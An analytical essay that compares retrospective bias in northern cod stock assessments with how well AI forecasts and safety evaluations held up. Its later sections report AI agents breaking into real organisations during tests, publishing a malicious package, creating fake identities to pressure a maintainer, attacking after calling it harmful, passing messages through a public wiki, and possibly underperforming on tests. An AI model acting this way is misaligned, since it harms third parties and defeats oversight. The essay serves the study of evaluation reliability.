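The newest assessment can also be wrong, but Edgar and colleagues argue that it should be the most accurate on average, since it has the longest run of data and benefits from everything learned since the earlier ones. That is reasonable, but old and new assessments may still share flaws. If both assume too low a natural death rate, the comparison will miss that error. Scientists everywhere may also have recently adopted more pessimistic assumptions in their models, which would make all the older work look too optimistic. The researchers checked for something like this by discarding everything after 2010 and using whichever assessment was newest then. Old estimates of depleted stocks still looked worse the more hindsight was available, although the other influences the researchers had found were no longer statistically significant in the smaller dataset.

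The other objection is more technical and, I think it is fair to say of any such study, easy to overlook.

Sorting stocks by their new estimates can produce the published pattern even when neither the old nor the new estimates are biased. Imagine 100 stocks, all truly at 0.40 of their historical maximum, and suppose every old and new estimate is off by 0.10, up or down at random. About half of the new estimates come out at 0.30, and an analyst classifies those stocks as overfished. Their old estimates are a mix of 0.30 and 0.50 that averages 0.40, so they look a third too high. The other half of the new estimates come out at 0.50, so the old estimates for those stocks, which also average 0.40, look a fifth too low.

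Edgar and colleagues tested for this by sorting the stocks according to their state five years before the final assessment year, and the results changed little. Sorting this way prevents an error specific to the final year from affecting which group a stock falls into. But the test is not conclusive, because a model run that is too low in its last year is often too low five years earlier as well. A better test would sort the stocks by evidence that neither assessment used, such as a separate survey.

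Sorting cannot explain the overall 11.5% bias, because that figure covers all the stocks together. The researchers also used a geometric mean, so an estimate 1.5 times too high cancels one 1.5 times too low. The general bias towards optimism is therefore better supported than the twofold error for collapsed stocks, which is probably somewhat inflated.

Published reactions have mostly concerned what fisheries agencies do about bias. Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, said in a news story reposted by Saving Seafood (2024) that many of the recommended measures were already in place and that many managers already look back at past trends. Froese and Pauly ask why agencies that knew of a strong bias had not used that knowledge to lower their latest estimates or at least widen the ranges. Both can be right, because an agency can check its past estimates every year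 and still publish the uncorrected figure.

### Northern cod since 2024

Canada's scientists now routinely test the northern cod model for retrospective bias, but the results have been hard to use. The table gives spawning stock biomass at the start of each year, in thousands of tonnes, from three successive Fisheries and Oceans Canada reports: *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024), *Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025), and the 2026 assessment.

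| Year | 2024 assessment | 2025 assessment | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 462 | 541 | 284 |
| 2023 | 425 | 496 | 291 |
| 2024 | 342 | 444 | 338 |
| 2025 | – | 524 | 449 |
| 2026 | – | – | 542 |

For the 2024 assessment, Regular and colleagues removed ten years of data one at a time and found no systematic bias in the estimates of the stock's size. A year later, the same test indicated that the model was underestimating the stock. Fisheries and Oceans Canada said the problem had not affected its reading of the stock's trajectory or status. The 2026 assessment then cut the estimate for 2025 from 524,000 to 449,000 tonnes and nearly halved the estimate for 2022. The new 95% range for 2022 is 198,000 to 410,000 tonnes, which does not overlap the earlier range of 433,000 to 677,000.

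The problem came from the tag returns, which had not risen with the catch. When a fleet lands more fish but no more tags, the model estimates that the fleet is taking a small share of a large stock, but the surveys and landings indicated a smaller stock. Fisheries and Oceans Canada suggests that fishermen may be reporting fewer of the tags they find, or that the stock may be growing in the north, where the tagging programme has little coverage. Changes in how many cod the survey can reach might also contribute. As an interim measure, the scientists left out all tagging data from 2020 onwards, and the estimates stabilised.

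The model now passes the test because the assessors dropped the tag data, which disagreed with the other data. Nobody knows yet whether the tag data were wrong. They had been pushing the estimate up, so it would be unfair to accuse the assessors of picking the flattering data.

A routine correction in 2025 would have increased the error. By then, the 2024 estimate of 342,000 tonnes appeared to have been 23% too low, as the figure had been revised to 444,000. Treating that one gap as rho and dividing the 2025 estimate by 0.77 would have raised it from 524,000 to about 680,000 tonnes, whereas the current figure for 2025 is 449,000.

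The revision also changed the estimated trend in the stock. The 2025 report showed no growth in the cod stock since 2017, but in the 2026 report the spawning stock has almost doubled since 2022, with most of the growth in the last two years. A phantom recovery would look like this, and the incomplete 2025 survey adds to the doubt. But there is also independent evidence that the recovery is real. Capelin, the cod's main prey, were close to their highest level since their own collapse, the cod were in better condition than before 2020, and the model's estimate of natural deaths had fallen. Another few years of data should show whether the recovery is real.

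### A limit that moved

Managers usually act on how the tonnage compares with the limit reference point, the stock size below which Canada expects serious harm. A stock below the limit is in what the department calls the Critical Zone, where fishing should be as low as possible. A stock above the limit is in the Cautious Zone or, if it is larger still, the Healthy Zone. A stock can move up a zone because there are more fish or because the limit has come down.

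From 2010 the limit for northern cod was the average spawning biomass of the 1980s. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Science Advisory Report 2022/041* (2022) put the stock at 411,000 tonnes in 2021, or 52% of the limit, which implies a limit of about 790,000 tonnes. In October 2023 a review meeting replaced that limit with 40% of BMSY, the biomass that would give the largest sustainable catch. The department's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) used a new model and put the 2021 stock slightly lower, at 368,000 tonnes, but that was 116% of the new limit. The stock left the Critical Zone because the limit fell, not because the stock had grown, and the department was open about this.

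In the next table, the limit is the biomass divided by the reported ratio. The last column compares each estimate with the old limit of 790,000 tonnes. Biomass and limits are in thousands of tonnes.

| Assessment | Biomass | Limit in use | Biomass as a share of that limit | Share of the old limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 411 | 790 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2021 stock, new method | 368 | 317 | 1.16 | 0.47 |
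| 2024 | 342 | 276 | 1.24 | 0.43 |
| 2025 | 524 | 259 | 2.02 | 0.66 |
| 2026 | 542 | 238 | 2.28 | 0.69 |

Between the 2021 and 2026 reports, the estimated biomass rose by 32%, but the reported status more than quadrupled. By the old standard, the stock would still be in the Critical Zone. The department now calls the stock healthy above 80% of BMSY, or about 475,000 tonnes, which is well below the old limit.

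(The department's 2024 documents describe the old limit as roughly 40% higher than the new one. That does not fit its other figures, since a limit of that size would have put the 2021 stock at more than 90% of it, not 52%. The new limit was about 40% *of* the old one, which may be how the slip arose.)

The definition has not changed since 2023, yet the limit has fallen by another quarter. BMSY is an output of the model and depends on how fast cod grow, mature and die. If the estimate of natural mortality rises, the model calculates that the sea can support fewer cod, and the limit falls. Fisheries and Oceans Canada warned in 2024 that rising natural mortality would therefore improve the reported status of an unchanged stock. By 2026 it acknowledged that perceived status had tended to improve with each assessment by more than the change in biomass could justify.

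### The case for the lower limit

The department's scientific argument is serious. The old model began in 1983, so it covered only a few years before the collapse, and the 1980s average was a stand-in for a limit that nobody could yet calculate. The new model goes back to 1954 and includes surveys of young cod, which let the scientists estimate how the number of young depends on the number of adults. They considered four possible limits: the 1970s average, the 1980s average, the biomass that would produce half the maximum number of young, and 40% of BMSY. They chose the last because it accounts for the survival and growth of young cod as well as their number, and because it fits national policy. They also found no clear stock size below which reproduction broke down.

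Jake Rice, formerly the department's chief scientist, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that changes in the ocean had put the old rebuilding target out of reach and that the department had been slow to admit it. He was not fully confident that the new limit was in the right place, but he was satisfied that the stock was well above the level at which low numbers would themselves hold back its growth. If he is right about the ocean, keeping the old limit would have meant closing the fishery indefinitely while waiting for the stock to reach a size the ocean could no longer support.

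The fishing union FFAW-Unifor had campaigned for a new model and limit for several years, and its *Turning the Tide* (2023) welcomed the change. Its campaign is a reason to examine the decision closely, but not evidence that the decision was wrong. The conservation group Oceans North, whose adviser attended the review, wrote in *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management* (2023) that updating models to fit the data was important.

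Critics mainly object to how people interpreted the new numbers. Oceans North (2025) said the change had created a misleading impression of growth. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) accuses the department of overstating the recovery by "shifting rebuilding benchmarks" and playing down the shortage of food and of older fish. Oceans North's *New DFO Definitions Don't Mean Northern Cod Population Is Healthy* (2025) also criticizes the upper line because managers set it, not scientists, which leaves it open to pressure from industry.

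The new limit has a weakness that stems from the old argument about what killed the cod. The scientists calculated BMSY from natural mortality averaged over the whole record, which includes the enormous peak of the early 1990s. If unreported fishing caused part of that peak, the average is too high and the limit is probably too low, though nobody has published an estimate of the size of the error.

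A limit has to reflect what the sea can support now, or it will be impossible to meet. But a limit that falls whenever conditions get worse will give little warning of a long decline. The simplest protection is to publish the tonnage and the stock's status under both the previous and new limits, so that readers can see how much of any improvement comes from more fish and how much from a lower limit.

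### Reopening the fishery

The 2024 reopening depended on the new limit. The March assessment gave a 22% chance that the stock was still in the Critical Zone, and a 62% chance that it would be smaller by 2027 even with no fishing. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod recommendations 2024* (2024) argued that national policy required measures to encourage stock growth, which had stalled. The government ended the moratorium anyway, set a commercial quota of about 19,000 tonnes, and capped catches from all sources at 21,317 tonnes.

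In 2025 Canada doubled the cod quota to 38,000 tonnes and raised the overall ceiling to 42,867 tonnes. The new ceiling was slightly above the highest catch the scientists had tested that year. They estimated a 71% chance that the stock would be smaller by 2028 with that tested catch and a 59% chance with no fishing, so most of the risk came from the cod's poor food supply rather than fishing. Slides from an industry group, posted by FisheryProgress, called the 2025 assessment "Very Positive!" and listed its retrospective pattern as a concern.

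So far the forecasts have been too pessimistic. In the 2026 assessment, the spawning stock is 60% larger than it was in 2024, and the chance of a decline by 2029 with no fishing has fallen to 21%. A check of this record for bias should include errors that made the stock look less safe as well as those that made it look safer.

For 2026, Oceans North (2026) asked the government to hold total catches at 42,867 tonnes until the growth had lasted longer. The government instead chose a commercial quota of 59,000 tonnes, and Oceana Canada expects foreign and recreational catches to bring the total above 65,000. The department projected a 36% chance of a smaller stock in 2029 at the lower figure and a 44% chance at about 64,000 tonnes. The two sides were arguing over this eight-point difference, which comes from a model whose estimate for 2022 had just been cut by 47%.

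## What the record of AI assessments shows

A growing number of dated claims about AI have been checked against later events, though AI has nothing like the archive of 986 stock assessments that Edgar and colleagues compared. The claims have erred in both directions. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI abilities would grow, and tests before release gave too little warning of the break-ins that AI agents (models that work on their own over many steps) carried out in 2026. But in a large experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology, the beginners succeeded far less than experts had expected.

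A claim counts here as too reassuring if people later found more ability or more dangerous behaviour than it had led them to expect, and as too alarming if they found less.

### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it.

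Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In 2025 Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had solved 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 models could complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate. Models reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

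Todd traces his own forecasting errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, and the new pace held. He also treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as small, though on a steadily improving curve it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If other forecasters made the same guess about the pace, their errors are less independent than they look.

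The forecasts were also scored early, which exaggerates how one-sided the errors were. Todd wrote in October 2026, and many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. A forecast that is too slow can be proved wrong as soon as the models pass it, but one that is too fast can't be proved wrong until its deadline. For example, Todd had forecast that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, and in October he could only say that this might prove too high. Early scoring can't explain a gap as wide as 32% against 94%, however.

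One of the late forecasts bears directly on safety. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on this test. The median answer was after 2030. The researchers then found that AI had already matched such a team. The model was OpenAI's o3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

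### The same model measured again

Testing one model twice should be the cleanest check because the thing measured stays the same, but in practice the model often changes between tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was a step up on earlier ones. Cooling Tower, a simulated network that AISI uses as an exercise, remained unsolved. About a month later, the model broke through Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and a second network in six of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

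AISI ran the retest on a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the model. Further training may have improved the model, in which case the reassuring first result was right when AISI published it. Luck could also explain part of the change, since a model that succeeds in 15% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about one time in five.

Anthropic ran a new 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before its staff began using the model widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic later acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the review, in monitored internal use. The review was too reassuring as a guide to the worst the model would do. But it may still have measured the model's tendencies accurately, because the worst event in several weeks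 will nearly always be worse than the worst event in a day. A fair test would compare the rate of bad behaviour per hour of use in both periods.

### Break-ins that testing did not foresee

Anthropic has described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

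Anthropic's earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, had described milder behaviour of the same sort. Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business, and Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer to search for users' login details. But Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company knew about the fault but underestimated how serious it could become, and it corrected that error in September 2026 by raising its rating of misalignment risk.

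Anthropic also had to correct its first account of the incidents. On 30 July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. So Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package believing it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers then restarted the model from points in the original run and edited the evidence in front of it. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did until the evidence became unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognise a real system. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on with the task.

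The number of known incidents also changed. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

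AISI, which has no AI product to sell, also made a reassuring error. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. To measure the models' full ability, it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

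AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. It was surprised by the severity of what followed. Still, nine runs in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere, because AISI had misconfigured some of the instructions, which made the task seem impossible within its intended limits. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages that later agents found and used.

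*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for AISI, replayed the attack with simulated responses and no internet connection. The researchers edited the model's summary of its own earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of these edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, yet it still attacked in every run with all 16. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would harm real people, so an assessment based on their answers would have understated the risk.

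OpenAI's incidents are harder to score. By mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In June an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI took nearly three months to disclose this, according to *'Expressed my disappointment'* (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI models under test also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes agents gaining administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud.

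Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had already reported early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. OpenAI also said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question, and that misalignment began to cause new kinds of real-world impact only this year. So OpenAI had given some warning before the Hugging Face attack. But a report of "early signs" is not an estimate of how often such behaviour would occur or how bad it could get, so neither that attack nor the Medicare breach can be scored as a missed forecast. The clearest error was one of emphasis, since OpenAI treated misalignment largely as a research question when it was about to cause damage.

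### Where experts expected too much danger

When the virology test came out, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warned that public AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 tested something close to this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three core tasks, as did four of the 77 who also had AI.

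Before the results were out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. These are the median predictions, from Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*:

| | Completing all core tasks, internet only | Completing all core tasks, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
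| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast of 27% was clearly wrong. With four successes among 77 people, the true rate probably lies between about 2% and 13%. The trial is much weaker evidence against the idea that AI helps. The median forecasts imply that AI would roughly double the success rate. The measured ratio between the two groups was 0.79, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a doubling. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, again with a wide range. The virologists' predictions imply a ratio of about 1.3, so they were close on the effect of AI, although they were furthest off on the number of successes. Their main mistake was to overestimate beginners' ability to do the work.

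The warning about amateurs looks premature for the models of mid-2025, but it may not be for those of late 2026. Even in the trial, people with AI got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

In virology, experts expected AI to pass the written test years later than it did, and expected AI users to do much better in the lab than they did. The difference matters because the experts in the 2025 forecasting study had tied their estimates of danger to the written test. They put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching top virologists on the test, which it had already done. Yet the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed later still gave a median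 of 0.3% for a similar event in 2028, and 0.2% after they saw the trial's results. The two groups were different people, but the later group's estimates did not show the fivefold increase, even though the condition had been met.

Company leaders have also erred on the alarming side by expecting AI abilities to arrive sooner than they did. Todd finds them only slightly too optimistic, since events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record. Of the five forecasts it had settled by August 2026, four had failed, and all four had predicted faster change than occurred. They included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. However, the ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions,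 which tend to be about dramatic change.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, has held up better than its critics or supporters might have guessed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%, which meant that progress was still slower than the scenario predicted but that their first estimate had been a little low.

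### The cases side by side

| Claim | Later finding | Direction of error | Same quantity measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models will solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Too reassuring | Yes |
| AI will solve a major open maths problem around 2054 (survey of researchers) | Apparently solved in September 2026 | Too reassuring | Yes |
| AI will match top virologists on a written test after 2030 | Already matched in 2025 | Too reassuring | Yes |
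| Mythos Preview cannot get through Cooling Tower | Three successes in ten about a month later | Too reassuring, if the model had not improved | Partly: same exercise, newer checkpoint |
| Claude models show mild recklessness and biased reasoning (system cards) | Break-ins at real organisations | Too reassuring about severity | No: different tasks and conditions |
| Three incidents, closer to operational failures (Anthropic, July) | Four incidents, with misaligned behaviour | Too reassuring | Mostly: same transcripts for the first three |
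| Open internet access is an acceptable risk in testing (AISI) | 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs | Too reassuring | No: a judgement against a count |
| Early signs of unintended internet use (OpenAI) | Hugging Face break-in | Unclear | No |
| No matching earlier claim | Medicare portal breach | Cannot be scored | No |
| 27% of novices with AI will complete the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | Too alarming | Yes |
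| AI risks turning amateurs into capable threat actors | No significant gain in completed tasks with mid-2025 models | Too alarming for that date | Partly: laboratory skill, not attacks |
| AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Musk) | Forecast missed | Too alarming | No agreed measure |
| Progress at the pace of *AI 2027* | About 75% of that pace | Too alarming | Yes, for the measurable predictions |

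More of these claims were too reassuring than too alarming, but they are not a random sample, so the totals mean little. It is more useful to look at how the errors differed by subject. Forecasters underestimated test scores, and developers and testers underestimated how badly an agent might behave. Experts overestimated what beginners would achieve in a laboratory. Correcting every AI assessment for optimism would improve the estimates of AI ability but probably worsen the estimates of what beginners would achieve.

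### Why nobody can compute a rho for AI yet

Mohn's rho averages the relative gaps between early and later estimates of one quantity. It can mislead when the forecasts concern different quantities, as two of those above do. The forecast of 32% on FrontierMath against an outcome of 94% gives a gap of −0.66, and the laboratory forecast of 27% against 5.2% gives +4.19. The average is about +1.8, which suggests that forecasters greatly overestimated AI. But counting failures instead of successes is equally valid, and it reverses that conclusion. Todd in effect predicted that models would fail on 68% of the problems, and they failed on 6%. The laboratory forecasters predicted 73% failures and saw 94.8%. The average gap is then about +5.1, which suggests that forecasters greatly overestimated how often AI and its users would fail. This problem does not arise with fish, since everyone counts the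 tonnes that are there.

Restricting the comparison to a single test would solve this, but tests become too easy as models improve. AISI has built progressively harder cyber evaluations since 2023 to keep pace. Once models solve nearly everything in a test, as they now do with FrontierMath, the test can no longer measure improvement. Developers also retire old models and keep training current ones, as they did with Mythos Preview. Checking whether a 2024 result was too low therefore requires a model that may have been retired or changed, whereas a fisheries scientist can return to the 1987 data at any time.

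Incidents are an even worse guide to the accuracy of assessments, because people investigate the assessments of models that went wrong. Suppose a developer correctly gives each of 100 models a 5% chance of causing a serious incident, and five of them cause one. Someone who checks only those five assessments will find that the developer called each model 95% safe, and will conclude that it understated the risk five times. The assessments look accurate only when the other 95 models are counted too.

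The public count of incidents also depends on what developers look for and choose to publish. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI released six cases in September 2026, the first under a new disclosure framework, so part of that autumn's rise in known cases came from a change in reporting. Four more cases followed in October, including two that OpenAI rated "critical" but had not found or disclosed until months after they happened. Outside researchers uncovered an episode in which OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board (Fortune, 2026). The agents stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggested to the researchers that the company knew. OpenAI also limited the outside review of the Hugging Face attack to roughly one week of events, which left out a separate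 compromise of its own systems.

Even a perfect record of predicting AI models' abilities would not show that assessments of their danger are accurate. Forecasts of test scores dominate any list of checked AI predictions because they are the easiest to check, but a safety assessment has to cover what will happen when people use the model. That depends on safeguards, on who has access and, as the laboratory trial showed, on whether users can turn good answers into results. Most developers' conclusions about risk are also expressed in words such as "low" and "very low", so nobody can calculate the difference between them.

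### A record that could be scored

The missing record for abilities would not be technically difficult to create. Developers would have to keep a copy of each model they release, along with the tools and instructions they used to test it. Somebody would also have to keep a fixed set of tasks secret so that no later model could train on them. Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks at release, and a year later the same model solves 30% with the best tools then available. The relative gap is (20 − 30) / 30, or −0.33. The average of such gaps over five or more models would be a rho for capability tests, provided everyone had agreed beforehand to count successes rather than failures. Repeating the test with the original tools too would show how much of the gap came from better tools and how much from chance.

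A model's conduct is harder to retest. Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI incident so that others can study it, and has run several models through a simulated copy. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The same scenario could be used to test models for years if they did not notice that it was a simulation. But Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay because it noticed too often for them to trust the results.

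Developers and testers can also write down predictions before release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) is close to such a prediction. AISI tested Astra before its public release and found that in simulations it made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. If Astra causes fewer incidents than those models over the same amount of comparable use, readers will be able to see that AISI's warning was too alarming. A numerical prediction would be better. The developer could state how many incidents of a given severity it expects per million hours of use, with a range, and later publish the hours and the count, even if the count is zero. After enough such predictions, readers could check the ranges too, since events that developers call 5% likely should happen about one time in 20.

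The laboratory trial already has most of these features. Its tasks are repeatable, it had a comparison group, and the forecasters made their predictions before they saw the results. They have also predicted that a repeat would find a median success rate with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They overestimated AI's help the first time and may now be underestimating it. Repeating the trial with current models would show whether they are.

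## Why AI safety tests can miss danger

Tests of AI models have underestimated the models' abilities, mostly for ordinary reasons. Testers run out of time, use poorer tools than later users will have, or test for the wrong thing. Anthropic describes several of these faults in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6, but the same faults can affect tests of any model. Readers can find signs of most of them in a developer's report.

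### Weak elicitation

A model's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, keeps notes for it and lets it try again. A low score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to speed up low-level code for AI chips. Anthropic had set a threshold of 300 times the original speed, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. With an experimental scaffold, the model reached 427 times the original speed. With the standard scaffold, the same model reached less than half that speed, well under the threshold.

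The effect isn't always so large. On a set of real software faults, Opus 4.6's score rose only from 80.8% to 81.4% when a prompt told it to use its tools more and to write its own checks first.

Outside testers can be less able than the developer to measure what a model can do. When they tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards intercepted some of their prompts, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered those prompts instead, and testers had to search the logs to find out which ones. Testers who used the programming interface got a refusal, and could either count it as a failure or retry the prompt on the older model. Either way, the score probably understated what Fable 5 could do without the safeguards.

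In principle, a model could also do badly on purpose to avoid the restrictions that a high score would bring. Anthropic looked for signs of this in 1,000 transcripts of Opus 4.6's tests and found none, but it conceded that the check could miss subtle cases.

A single score from one setup doesn't show how much ability the testers missed. A better report includes scores from several scaffolds and notes whether those scores were still rising when the testers stopped. Research nets similarly missed cod in 1984 and 1985, but in a fishery that error is on the safe side because it makes the stock look smaller than it is.

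### Tests that models already pass

Opus 4.6 solved nearly every problem in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when given 30 attempts at each. It also passed most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability. Such tests are saturated, meaning their scores no longer distinguish a model just above the test's level from one far above it.

METR has had the same difficulty. It estimates the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete half the time. This requires tasks that the model fails. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set but found that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks. In February, its progress report (METR, 2026) called the expanded set "nearly saturated". By November, METR had added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities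 were also getting harder to measure.

When a model saturates a test for a dangerous capability, it has passed, so the result alone gives no reassurance. Bias comes in when the developer must still reach a verdict and turns to softer evidence. Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Its automated tests could no longer rule this out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It called the resulting case "more tenuous than for any previous model". A report's reassuring conclusion warrants caution when the model passed the test and the conclusion rests on other evidence.

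A developer may also change the threshold. In one Anthropic trial, experts wrote a protocol for a difficult virology task with a model's help, and graders counted the critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 errors as a warning sign. It lowered that threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the difficulty of carrying out a protocol in a real laboratory. The average was 5.6 errors with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, so both results were above both thresholds. But the change increased Opus 4.5's margin from 1.1 errors to 3.8. The reason for the change may well be sound, as it may have been for the new cod limit, but readers need to see the result against both thresholds.

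The closest parallel in the cod fishery is the trawlers' catch rate, which stayed high after 1988 while the stock shrank. Like a saturated test, it gave much the same reading under very different conditions. A saturated test's fault is easier to notice, however, because its readings are stuck at the alarming end of the scale, while the catch rate was stuck at the reassuring end.

### Narrow coverage

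*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the steps that most capability evaluations follow. Testers list the ways a model could cause harm, choose a safe stand-in task for each, and try to get the model to do it. If the model fails, they infer that it can't do the dangerous task either. This inference holds only if the dangerous task requires the skill that the stand-in measures. If the model could cause the same harm another way, or cause a harm that nobody listed, it can fail every test and still be dangerous.

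The UK government's hacking exercise of July 2026, for example, was meant to measure skill, and it revealed a danger in the models' conduct only because agents attacked real targets. Anthropic's alignment tests of Opus 4.6 also missed some mild misbehaviour, which METR noted when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by the model. METR suspected that the tests had missed more.

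Most tests also examine the model alone, although the danger often depends on what a person can do with it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, usually stops once the model gives one, without checking whether a user could act on it. Static tests also miss the help that someone might get from a long series of exchanges. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing three groups: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. Dividing the performance of people with the model by that of people without it measures how much the model adds.

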